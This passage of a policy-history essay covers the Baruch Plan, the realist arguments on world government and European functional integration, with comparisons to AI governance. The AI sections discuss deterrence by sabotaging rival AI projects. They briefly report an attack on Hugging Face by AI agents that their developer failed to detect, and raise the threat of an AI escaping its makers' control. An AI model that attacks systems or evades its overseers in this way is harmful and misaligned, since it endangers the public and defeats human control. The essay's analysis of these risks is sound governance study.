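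President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had changed the plan in several ways. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. His version returned most mining and refining to private companies. He also insisted that the process begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

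Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, before any system of control had been shown to work. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected the Americans to accept.

Baruch spent much of the negotiations on the veto, although Acheson and others thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the rest could punish it only by going to war, which they could do with or without a vote in the Security Council. The Authority would have owned mines and reactors, but it could not have overpowered the Soviet Union or the United States, much as Kant's league would have had no power to compel its members.

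In December 1946 the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto, because a system of control was pointless without the Soviet Union. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for so many reasons that removing any one of them would not have saved it. Better-run negotiations would probably have failed too.

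The order of the steps was itself a problem. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and uranium supplies. Baruch's plan required it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything of comparable value. The Americans could then withdraw and keep what they had learned. Gromyko's order would have put the risk on the United States instead. Because only the United States had the bomb, no obvious sequence would have kept both sides equally safe throughout.

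Inspection raised a similar difficulty, because inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb programme would also have found targets for American bombers. With less access, they might have missed such a programme. Stalin also opposed foreign inspection, and had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

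Many American officials saw no need to compromise because they expected a long monopoly on the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would take twenty years to build one. Two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, which proved almost exactly right. But Groves controlled the secret information, so few people could challenge him, and his estimate shaped Truman's policy.

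The failure is evidence that states will refuse even a limited world authority over the weapons they care about most. But it is only one case, and an unusually hard one, because one side was a secretive dictatorship and the other had a monopoly on the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

### The comparison with AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these years for lessons that might apply to controlling later technologies, including AI. Their most hopeful finding is that the US government officially proposed to hand over the most powerful weapon in the world while no other country had it. A frightening new technology can make radical plans respectable, and even hard-headed officials may back them. But such support is easily lost. Baruch and Truman lost interest within months, and the exposure of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946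 turned much of the public against cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe advise scientists to learn politics and find allies early, since Oppenheimer and his colleagues had no good answer when Truman handed their plan to Baruch. They also note that respectable people began to discuss preventive war when agreement looked unlikely.

Most of the differences they list would make AI harder to control. In the 1940s governments owned nearly everything related to atomic energy. Private companies develop most AI, it is already used throughout the economy, and entering the field costs less. Nuclear tests and uranium supplies are also easier to monitor than AI. Once a country can be sure of hitting back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but there is no obvious point at which further progress in AI stops being worth having. The destruction of Hiroshima had also shown the world what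 the bomb could do, whereas the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in 2026 was a much smaller warning.

Other differences might make an agreement on AI easier to reach than one on the atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other, and had less directly opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. They also suggested that a bargain might have been easier if the two superpowers had been equally strong. Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly on advanced AI, so neither would have to disarm first while the other caught up.

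*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. This is true, but it leaves out how lopsided the offer was. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear case partly supports this, since governments agreed in 1957 to a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency. But by 1959 the superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads, up from fewer than 20 in 1947.

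## The realists: a world state necessary but out of reach, 1944–1979

The world federalists' best-informed critics shared their goal. These critics were realists, who explain international politics by states' pursuit of power and security in a world with no authority above them. Scheuerman, in *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, finds that the generation of realists who dominated the subject in the United States from the late 1930s into the 1960s was open to changing this. He finds that many recent realists oppose any such plan, which is how textbooks tend to present realists in general. The earlier generation included Reinhold Niebuhr, a Protestant theologian, and two lawyers who had left Germany, Hans Morgenthau and John Herz. All three came to believe that humanity needed some form of world state to be safe from nuclear war, but that nobody could create one yet.

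### Communities before governments

Niebuhr saw the need for a world state before the atomic bomb. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), he argued that modern production, transport and communication had made peoples dependent on one another, and that this dependence pointed towards a world community and eventually a world state. In his 1949 article "The Illusion of World Government", he attacked people who hoped to create a world state by writing a constitution. He wrote that governments do not come into being by decree, except where a tyrant imposes them, and that once they exist, they can do only a limited amount to hold a community together.

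The second claim rests on Niebuhr's view that most people obey most laws because the laws match what their community already accepts, and that the police deal with the few who don't. If an entire nation refused to obey a world government, that government would need an army, and it would then be fighting the kind of war it existed to prevent.

The federalists' favourite example was the American Constitution of 1787, which turned thirteen quarrelling states into one country. Niebuhr pointed out that the phrase "a more perfect union" in its preamble implies that a union already existed. The colonists had by then fought a war together. Speer (1968), in *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, replied that it was hard to find a better case than the American Civil War of a government using force to unify people whom everything else was dividing. Realists often cited the same war as a warning against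 federations. Speer has a point, though the war killed more than 600,000 people and neither side had nuclear weapons.

Niebuhr also saw three forces that might already be binding the world together: economic dependence, some sense of moral obligation to foreigners, and the fear of mutual destruction. Einstein and Reves had relied mostly on the fear of destruction. Niebuhr answered that many peoples had formed a community because they feared a common enemy, but none on record had done so because they feared each other, as Americans and Russians did in 1949.

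Morgenthau worked out the argument most fully in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), which became the standard American textbook on the subject. In Speer's summary, permanent peace requires a world state, a world state requires a world community, and a sense of world community can develop only after national leaders reduce the tensions between them through skilful diplomacy.

The middle step depends on Morgenthau's explanation of peace inside countries. He agreed with Hobbes that this peace requires a state, but he took civil wars as evidence that a state is not enough. People must also expect roughly fair treatment, so that they will accept individual defeats, and their loyalties must cut across one another. An employer and a worker on opposite sides of a strike may belong to the same church or vote for the same party, so neither treats the other as an enemy in everything. The state then needs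 to use force only in exceptional cases. Morgenthau found little shared sense of fairness between nations, and he thought national loyalty outranked all other loyalties.

Morgenthau asked of a world state the three questions that John Stuart Mill had asked of any proposed government: would people accept it, would they do what was necessary to keep it standing, and would they let it do its job? He answered no to all three. Speer objected that Mill was asking about willingness, while Morgenthau was asking whether a complete world society already existed. Polls in Western countries gave some evidence of willingness. Depending on the wording, between a large minority and a substantial majority wanted a world government strong enough to keep the peace. But the polls address only Mill's first question, and Americans' reluctance to share the secret of the bomb suggests that Morgenthau was right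 about the second.

Morgenthau also did not think a federation could avoid the problem by dividing sovereignty between the world and its members. As Scheuerman explains, Morgenthau took sovereignty to mean the ability to use overwhelming power against anyone who breaks the law, not freedom from law. Switzerland and the United States have that ability, even if their complicated constitutions hide it. An authority over the great powers would need it too, and the Baruch Plan's atomic authority had lacked it.

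Morgenthau did want some steps taken at once, and by 1960 he supported an international agency with wide authority over nuclear energy and the production of nuclear weapons. Yet he was also a hard-liner on the Cold War, and in the late 1950s he criticised President Eisenhower for being too anxious to avoid war. *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* (2012) reports a complaint by Speer and the historian Campbell Craig that Morgenthau called a world state necessary while insisting that only military strength could settle the contest with the Soviet Union. The two positions are compatible if the balance of power has to keep the peace until a community has formed. The argument then depends on how long that takes, and Morgenthau never estimated it.

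### The state that can no longer protect

In 1950 Herz described a different obstacle, which he called the *security dilemma*. A state that cannot be sure of its neighbours' intentions arms to protect itself. The neighbours, equally unsure of its intentions, arm in turn, and the first state ends up with more weapons but no more safety. Niebuhr and Morgenthau traced conflict to the human desire for power. Herz rejected their dark view of human nature, and his argument holds even if every government wants only to be left alone.

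He combined this with a theory of why people had accepted sovereign states, set out in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). From the seventeenth century, a large state could keep enemy armies away from most of its people by defending its frontier, which Herz compared to a hard shell. Subjects obeyed the state in return for this protection, which was also why Hobbes saw no need for a government over states. Bombers could fly over the shell, and nuclear missiles made it nearly useless. The strongest states in history could now destroy any enemy but could not protect their own cities. The article opens by describing the resulting confusion, in which experts gave assurances that a nuclear stalemate had ruled out major war while the arms race continued as if nobody believed them.

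Herz thought a world state was out of reach partly because the security dilemma it would end also keeps states from forming one, since the first to give up its weapons would be the most exposed. His *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959) proposed a "holding operation", a period of restraint in which the superpowers would lower the risk of war while people slowly came to see the survival of humanity as a national interest.

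The argument that the three men shared runs roughly as follows, although none of them set it out in this form:

1. States can no longer protect their people from nuclear-armed rivals.
2. As long as those rivals have no authority above them, nuclear war is possible, and over a long enough period it is likely.
3. Only an authority stronger than any state can remove this danger for good.
4. Therefore humanity needs a world state in order to be safe.
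5. A government can hold together only people who already form a community, unless it rules them by terror.
6. No world community exists, and no constitution can create one quickly.
7. Therefore nobody can create an acceptable world state now.

Niebuhr and Morgenthau concentrate on the fifth and sixth steps. Herz supports the seventh with a separate argument, that the security dilemma would keep states armed even if their peoples felt some loyalty to one another. The two conclusions are consistent, since a world state can be both necessary and out of reach. The two ways out of this predicament are to build the community first, which was the appeal of integrating states task by task, or to show that one of the first three steps is false.

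### Why other realists preferred anarchy

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist of the next generation, began close to this position. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he wrote that world government was a logically sound remedy for war but could not be achieved in practice. Twenty years later, in *Theory of International Politics*, he argued that even trying to create one would be dangerous. He reasoned that states will give power to a central agency only if it can protect them, and that the more they fear one another, the stronger it has to be. But the stronger it is, the harder each state will fight to control it before a rival does. He concluded that the prospect of world government "would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war".

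Waltz supported this by noting that the deadliest conflicts of the century after Napoleon took place within states. The Taiping Rebellion in China may have killed 20 million people. The century he chose favours his argument, because the two world wars that followed were between states. His reasoning about control of the centre is stronger than this evidence, and it applies best to a government set up by states that still fear each other. Scheuerman notes that Morgenthau never accepted that every attempt at world government must end in civil war. Morgenthau thought states would stop fearing each other before they formed a world government. He and Waltz would therefore have given a statesman in 1979 much the same advice, but they disagreed about whether that advice would ever change.

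Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who taught in Britain, thought that states already had much of what a world government was supposed to provide. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977) he described a society of states that maintains order through the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, the special role of the great powers and even limited war. He objected to the "domestic analogy", the assumption that states need a government because individuals do. Hobbes's individuals are all vulnerable, since the weakest can kill the strongest in his sleep. A large state is less vulnerable because it can keep watch at all hours, can feed itself, and has usually had time to recover from a first blow. Bull also thought that peoples who hate each other may do less harm in separate states than in a shared one.

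Bull's account fits ordinary diplomacy better than Hobbes's war of all against all, and even Morgenthau believed that states had mostly kept to international law for four hundred years. But Bull's reply to Hobbes depends on states being hard to destroy, and he recognised that nuclear weapons had raised the question of whether a single sudden blow might now decide a war. If it could, states would be much more like individuals in Hobbes's state of nature than they were when he published Leviathan in 1651.

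### How deterrence seemed to solve the problem

Most realists came to rely on nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, hidden in submarines and hardened silos, and an enemy destroys 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack. The remaining 50 can still destroy 50 cities. If both sides have forces like this, neither gains anything by striking first, however hostile they are, and neither has to hurry in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. Strategists call this stable deterrence. *Mutual assured destruction* is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

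This changes the second step of the argument. Rivals no longer need a common authority to keep them from attacking, because the certainty of retaliation deters them. It also weakens the security dilemma. A missile submarine that can survive an attack protects its owner without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate, so the other side doesn't need to respond with more weapons. Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful. Herz had already retracted part of his theory in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968). States had not faded away as he had expected. Peoples leaving colonial rule wanted sovereign territory, and the most destructive weapons mainly prevented their own use.

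By the 1980s the classical realists' idea of a world state seemed embarrassing for such tough-minded thinkers, but later scholars have taken it more seriously. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Craig (2008) argues that deterrence only postponed the problem. It has to work as long as rival states have nuclear weapons, which he takes to mean until "the death of the sun", a phrase he quotes from the novelist Martin Amis. The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war over an issue that did not threaten the basic security of either. A faulty warning system, a panicking leader or a provocation by a third party could do the same again.

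Craig's argument, like Einstein's, holds only if the yearly risk of war does not keep falling towards zero. Even then, it does not show that a world state would do better. A world state would face its own yearly risk of civil war, which nobody knows how to estimate, and Craig gives no reason to think that risk would be smaller. He also doubts that technology can remove the danger, because cheap decoys can fool missile defences and no president could be sure that a first strike had destroyed every enemy weapon.

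Scheuerman draws a different lesson from the same writers. He thinks they were right to want a world state in the long run and to insist that it be able to overpower lawbreakers, so he criticises present-day reformers who hope for global government without a state. But he also takes their warning about community seriously. He thinks they were wise not to specify what would replace shared language, religion and history worldwide, because nothing rules out new kinds of attachment. This leaves the possibility open but does not change the sixth step of the argument.

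The political scientist Daniel Deudney challenges the fifth step. In *Bounding Power* (2007), as Craig describes it, he argues that political units have repeatedly merged when weapons made violence between them unbearable, as tribes and fiefdoms did, and that it would be surprising if this never happened for the whole planet. In this account, fear of a shared danger can unite people in a way that Niebuhr thought only community could. Deudney does not think the outcome is inevitable, and states may choose anarchy until it ends in nuclear war. He proposes a world republic that would divide and restrain power, as the American founders tried to do. Its government could stay small because it would have no foreign enemies, which governments often use to justify heavy taxes, conscription and the suppression of dissent.

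There would be less to gain from controlling a republic like this than from controlling the world government Waltz imagined, so his argument about civil war would apply less strongly. But the republic would still have to disarm the great powers, or at least prevent them from using their weapons, and it is hard to see how it could do that while staying weak. The historical pattern is also less encouraging than it sounds, because many of the mergers Deudney has in mind came about through conquest, which nuclear weapons have made suicidal.

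### Could rivals deter each other over AI?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a version of deterrence for AI in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, since the rival might use it to dominate everyone or carelessly lose control of it. Other powers would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert interference in the model's training, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this, none will try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* and claims that it already describes the AI powers' position.

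If the proposal works, it would do for AI what mutual assured destruction did for nuclear weapons, and the classical realists' argument would again fail at its second step. The proposal has to meet the same conditions as mutual assured destruction.

The first condition is that both sides are vulnerable. States may well be vulnerable to a rival's superintelligence, although this is still a forecast, whereas Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. Such a system might end nuclear deterrence, for instance by finding hidden submarines or making missile defence work. Craig's reasons for trusting neither defences nor a first strike were based on the technology of 2008. Data centres are large, expensive and easy to hit. But nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side's weapons are safe from attack, so a government that protects its missiles makes everyone safer. Deterrence by sabotage, by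 contrast, works only while AI projects remain exposed, and it will weaken each time a government succeeds in burying, scattering or guarding its own, as every government will want to do.

Violations must also be visible. Satellites detect a missile launch within minutes, and a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. It is much less clear what counts as a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus on the point at which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, replied in 2025 that chips and electricity are poor guides to how close a rival is to that point, because a better algorithm can matter more than a larger data center. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many American observers with a model that needed less computing power than they expected. A government that judges rivals by their chips and electricity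 may miss a breakthrough or attack a project that poses no threat. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the line would have to be drawn earlier in development, where rivals could see someone cross it and still have time to respond.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered that deterrence has always worked with unclear lines and imperfect intelligence. This is true of the Cold War, but the uncertainty then was mostly about how a government would respond to an act that everyone could see. With AI, the act itself may go unseen. OpenAI missed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, although it had far better access to them than any foreign spy would. Large training runs are easier to find than stray agents, but spies would also have to learn what a model can do.

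Finally, the threat has to be believable and sufficient. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the harm, based on an estimate of the danger. Sabotage also only delays a project, because engineers can repair a corrupted model or restart it from a copy. Preventive attacks on weapons programmes have precedents, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials in the 1960s discussed destroying China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, but decided against it. A missile strike on a Chinese or American data centre today would be an attack on a nuclear power, so the fear of nuclear war that is supposed to support this kind of deterrence might instead prevent anyone from carrying out the threat. A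 government that believed it was about to lose everything might strike anyway, and neither possibility looks stable.

Sabotage could still slow a reckless project and give governments a reason to negotiate. But it is a much weaker permanent substitute for agreement than nuclear deterrence, and this weakness makes the realists' second premise more plausible for AI than it was for the bomb. It does not do the same for their third premise, because inspectors under a treaty might do what threats cannot. Morgenthau, however, would have asked who could punish a great power that expelled the inspectors.

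AI might affect Niebuhr's point about fear more than the rest of the argument. Nations always controlled the bomb, so people who feared it feared another nation. An AI system that escaped its makers' control would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, which is closer to the common enemy that has united peoples before. But a government that fears its rival's AI more than its own will still see the rival as the enemy.

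## Integration task by task: Mitrany, Haas and the European experience, 1943–2009

Niebuhr and Morgenthau thought that a world government would have to wait for a world community, and neither could say how long that would take. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in Britain, had already proposed a way to build such a community in his pamphlet *A Working Peace System* (1943). He advised governments to stop arguing about sovereignty and set up international agencies for particular jobs, such as running railways, shipping or air traffic. This approach is called *functionalism*. Morgenthau came to admire it, and in his introduction to a new edition of the pamphlet he argued that the future of civilisation depended on whether it could work.

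### Authority in slices

Mitrany observed that each task has its own natural area. Railways need organising across a continent, shipping across oceans and aviation across the whole world. He concluded that each agency's members and powers should depend on its task, a principle he summed up as "form follows function". He didn't mind that this would produce an untidy set of overlapping agencies with different members.

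A government would give each agency only as much authority as its job required. Mitrany described this as handing over a slice of sovereignty. A government that would never give up its independence as a whole might let an international body run air traffic control, because it would lose little and its own aircraft would be safer.

Mitrany expected loyalty to come later, because people would become attached to whatever met their needs. As the agencies multiplied, people in different countries would depend on the same ones and have more to lose from war. Frontiers would stay where they were but gradually matter less. Large companies already worked this way, and Mitrany worked for one, Unilever (Rosenboim 2013).

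Mitrany's favourite example was the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power agency that Lilienthal had run. The Tennessee basin covers parts of seven American states, and its floods crossed state lines. In 1933 Congress created one agency for the whole valley without amending the Constitution. But the seven states already shared a federal government with its own courts, taxes and army, so the example doesn't show that independent countries could do the same.

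Mitrany distrusted constitutions because they divide up powers before anyone knows what problems will arise, and are then hard to change. In the 1930s he had watched the American Supreme Court strike down parts of the New Deal under a constitution written in 1787. He also thought constitutions make people argue about principles when they might agree on practical steps. "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety," he wrote in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), where he complained that reformers would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

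Mitrany distrusted regional unions for a different reason. He thought a united Europe would have its own frontier, foreign policy and patriotism, and would compete with other blocs much as states compete now. Reves had made the same complaint about earlier mergers, but he proposed a world government, while Mitrany proposed to stop organising by territory.

Mitrany said much less about who would settle disputes between agencies that wanted the same money or steel. It is also unclear why cooperation on technical services would spread to armed force. Members of the Universal Postal Union had cooperated to deliver letters across most of the world's borders since the 1870s, but they still fought each other in the First World War.

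### What the High Authority could decide

The main test of Mitrany's idea took place in the kind of regional union he distrusted. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Jean Monnet, who ran France's programme of economic reconstruction, had largely devised the plan. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, explain that coal and steel were scarce and that the United States was about to let West Germany run its own industry again. West Germany's neighbours feared it might deprive them of supplies or build another war machine. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined the plan, and the six countries signed a treaty in April 1951.

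The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, available from the CVCE archive in Luxembourg) put a High Authority in charge of the Community. National governments chose eight of its nine members by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. Members could not take instructions from any government and decided by majority vote. Their decisions bound coal and steel companies directly, without any national parliament passing a law.

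| What the High Authority could do | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|
| Tax coal and steel production at up to 1 per cent of its value | Nobody's; a higher rate needed two-thirds of the Council of Ministers |
| Ban cartels, block mergers and fine the companies involved | Nobody's |
| Set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis | Nobody's, though it had to consult the Council first |
| Share out scarce coal and steel among the member states | Nobody's, if the Council could not agree unanimously on a plan |
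| Set production quotas in a "manifest crisis" | A majority of the Council |
| Penalise a government that broke the treaty | Two-thirds of the Council |

The Council had one minister from each country. A majority normally meant four of the six, including at least one country that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel. Only France and West Germany produced that much. Neither could block a majority that included the other, so no government had a veto over quotas. In a shortage, the High Authority gained power if the ministers failed to agree, whereas in most international bodies nothing happens when members disagree.

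Several institutions could restrain the High Authority. A court of seven judges could annul its decisions at the request of a government, the Council or an affected company. In most cases, the judges could review only whether a decision was legal, not whether it made economic sense. An assembly of 78 members of national parliaments, which later grew into the European Parliament, could dismiss the entire High Authority by a two-thirds vote. A government could also demand a remedy if a decision threatened lasting damage to its country's economy, and go to court if it did not get one.

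The treaty limited how far the High Authority could go in penalising a government. When a state broke the rules, the High Authority gave it a deadline, and the state could appeal to the court. If the state still refused, the High Authority could, with the approval of two-thirds of the Council, withhold money from it and let the other members suspend free trade in coal and steel with it. If that failed too, the High Authority could only take the matter back to the Council. It had no force to use against a government, and Niebuhr would have said that it had to rely on a community instead.

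### What it did in practice

Alter and Steinberg find that governments and companies regularly ignored the rules. When the common market in coal opened in February 1953, the tariffs and quotas that members agreed to abolish were not in force. France kept controlling its steel prices in breach of the treaty. Companies had to publish their prices and stick to them, but the High Authority admitted in 1954 that breaking this rule was more common than obeying it. It then allowed companies to deviate from their published prices by up to 2.5 per cent. French and Italian steel producers challenged the change, and the court ruled against the High Authority.

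In 1959 Europe had too much coal, and the High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted the Authority's help, but France, West Germany and Italy refused. With the Council evenly split and both large coal producers, France and West Germany, opposed, the Authority could not act, and each government dealt with the crisis in its own way.

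The Council did declare a manifest crisis for steel in 1981. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work, imposed quotas on about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg give four reasons for the change. Everyone now agreed that demand would not recover and that plants had to close. National rescues had been expensive and had failed, so ministers were glad to let officials in Brussels take the blame. Foreign governments were already dealing with the Community as a single party in trade disputes over steel. And the treaty was due to expire in 2002, so the Commission could not keep its new powers for ever.

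The quotas did not create a lasting demand for European control. When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, some companies asked the Commission to step in, but governments refused. Although the Community had little effect on how companies made or sold steel, its achievement was large. Its main political purpose was to reassure Germany's neighbours, and it helped to end the contest for control of heavy industry that had divided France and Germany since 1918.

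### How spillover is supposed to work

Ernst Haas, a German-born American political scientist, was more hopeful. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) used the Community's early years as a case study of how a political community forms across national borders. He kept Mitrany's idea of starting with particular tasks but doubted that useful services alone would win people's loyalty. In his account, which became known as *neofunctionalism*, companies, trade unions and political parties pursue their own interests. When a European body can give them what they want, they start to direct their demands to it, and their loyalties gradually follow.

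*Spillover* is the process by which integration in one field creates pressure for integration in another. Scholars who developed Haas's theory usually distinguish three kinds. *Functional spillover* happens because governments cannot do one task properly without taking on others connected to it. *Political spillover* happens when organised groups see a benefit in further integration and press their governments for it. *Cultivated spillover* happens when officials in the common institutions propose new tasks and put together bargains that give each government something it wants.

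Applied to the move from coal and steel to a general common market, the mechanism runs as follows:

1. Six countries create a common market in two products but keep most of their own policies on transport, wages and trade with the rest of the world.
2. These policies distort the market. Railways charge more for foreign coal and steel, and governments help their own producers with cheap loans and changes in the exchange rate. The High Authority can do little about this, because its powers cover only coal and steel.
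3. Groups that want a larger market organise across borders. The German Social Democrats, who had opposed the coal and steel treaty, voted for the common market in 1957.
4. Officials supply the plan. Monnet left the High Authority in 1955 to campaign for further integration with parties and unions. Pierre Uri, one of its economists, drafted much of the report on which the negotiations were based.
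5. In March 1957 the six governments sign the Treaties of Rome, which set up a common market for nearly all goods and provide for common policies on transport, agriculture and foreign trade.

All of this happened, but it is less clear that each step caused the next. The Dutch government proposed the general common market, while coal and steel producers were mostly content to keep their national markets separate. Governments had also rejected a plan for a transport community, although the theory would predict the strongest pressure for integration there. And they made the new institutions weaker than the old ones. The High Authority could withhold money from a government that broke the rules, while the Commission could only ask a court to declare that the government had failed to meet its obligations. Historians and political scientists such as Alan Milward and Andrew Moravcsik have argued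 that governments created the common market because their economies increasingly depended on trade, and would have wanted it even without the earlier steps.

The courts provide better evidence of spillover. The coal and steel treaty required national courts to refer questions about the validity of Community acts to the European Court. The Treaty of Rome kept this procedure and extended it to questions about the meaning of European law. *Costa v ENEL* reached the European Court this way after an Italian citizen challenged his electricity bill, and in 1964 the judges ruled that European law took precedence over national law. Later litigants could rely on each such ruling, and national courts came to enforce a principle that no government had put in a treaty. This is close to the process Haas described, although he expected industries to drive it rather than lawyers and judges.

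### Where it stopped

Nuclear energy looked like an ideal next field because it was new, technical and expensive, and had few established companies to protect. The Treaties of Rome created a separate agency for it, Euratom, which would run joint research, control the supply of uranium and legally own the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use. On paper, this was a regional and purely civilian version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

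Euratom never managed to pool its members' nuclear technology. France was building an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1960, and wanted reactors that ran on natural uranium so that it would not depend on American fuel. The other members increasingly preferred American designs. Each large country saw its nuclear industry as a national asset. Euratom's own research centre spent years on a type of reactor that nobody ordered. Cheap oil also made nuclear power much less urgent. By the late 1960s the members could no longer agree on a long-term research programme. Euratom's inspections of civilian nuclear material did work, and they continue today. Members accepted inspection more easily because it did not require them to share their technology or give up a lead.

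The French boycott of 1965–66 was a more direct test of Haas's theory. Walter Hallstein, the president of the Commission, offered the kind of package that cultivated spillover requires. France would get the permanent funding for agriculture that it wanted, but the money would come from the Community's own revenues, and the European Parliament would gain some control over the budget. The treaty also required the Council to take more decisions by majority vote from 1966. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, rejected both the package and the move to majority voting, and French ministers stayed away from the Council from July 1965 to January 1966.

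France ended its boycott after a compromise in which it insisted that talks must continue until everyone agreed whenever a very important national interest was at stake. The other five members did not accept this as a rule, but for nearly twenty years governments mostly behaved as if it were one. Haas was still partly right about France. French farmers had a lot to lose from the boycott, their main union campaigned against de Gaulle in the presidential election of December 1965, and he failed to win in the first round. The farmers had enough influence to make leaving the Community politically damaging for him, but not enough to make him accept a stronger one.

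Haas conceded in the late 1960s that he had underestimated leaders who cared more about national independence than about economic gain. By 1975, when he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, he thought that problems such as energy and currencies tied European countries to partners outside Europe, so he saw no reason to expect authority to keep moving to Brussels.

The retraction came too early. Once tariffs had gone, differences in national product rules became the main obstacle to trade inside the Community. Large companies campaigned to remove them, the Commission under Jacques Delors drew up a programme to do so, and in 1986 governments signed a treaty that brought back majority voting for most of it. A single currency followed. The mechanism worked much as Haas had described it in 1958, but after a pause of about twenty years that he had not predicted. His theory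 can explain why pressure for integration builds, but it is little help in predicting when governments will give way.

In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks accept that integration often begins because existing governments are the wrong size for a problem, but argue that what happens next depends on who takes part in the decision. As long as integration was mostly about trade and technical rules, the public left it to officials and interest groups. From the early 1990s it affected currencies, borders and citizenship, and governments began to put treaties to referendums. Voters then considered national identity as well as practical results. People who think of themselves only as members of their nation are the most likely to oppose integration, and parties of the nationalist right can win their votes by campaigning against it. In 1992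 Danish voters rejected the treaty that created the European Union, and in 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution.

According to this theory, called *postfunctionalism*, successful integration can create opposition to itself. Mitrany expected people to become loyal to the institutions that served them, but many accepted the services and resented the authority that came with them. Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 fits this view. The EU's decision that year to borrow on a large scale to pay for recovery from the pandemic fits it less well, and suggests that a serious enough crisis can still push governments into further integration.

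In sixty years of integration in other fields, none of these pressures brought the members' armies under the common control that a world state would need. France proposed a European army in 1950, and the six governments signed a treaty in 1952 to create one, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954.

### When spillover worked

Several conditions seem to have made spillover more likely in Europe. The evidence comes from only one region, so some of them may be particular to its history.

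- **National solutions had failed.** Governments accepted steel quotas in 1981 after years of expensive rescues, whereas in 1959 they still believed that they could handle the coal crisis alone.
- **Half-finished integration was costly.** Abolishing tariffs while keeping different product rules left companies with obstacles that they noticed every day.
- **Organised groups could act on those costs.** Companies could lobby in Brussels, and individuals could rely on European law in national courts.
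- **The common institutions had some independence.** They had their own officials, a source of money and judges whose rulings national courts would apply.
- **No major member wanted to keep a lead for itself.** Euratom failed to pool reactor technology largely because France did.
- **Governments could limit their risk.** They agreed more easily to powers that covered a narrow field, required a vote of ministers or had an expiry date.
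- **Most voters did not see it as a question of identity.** Integration became much harder once they did.
- **Members did not depend on each other's goodwill for their safety.** American forces protected Western Europe, so France and West Germany could argue about coal without preparing for war with each other.

A field does not need to meet every condition, but missing one can be enough to stop integration. Euratom had its own officials, a narrow field and a mostly indifferent public, but it could not overcome France's wish for an independent nuclear programme. An international agency for AI could face the same difficulty if its leading members hoped to stay ahead. The last condition is the hardest to reproduce worldwide, because there is no outside power to protect the great powers from one another.

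## Whether democracy can work for the whole world, 1995–2026

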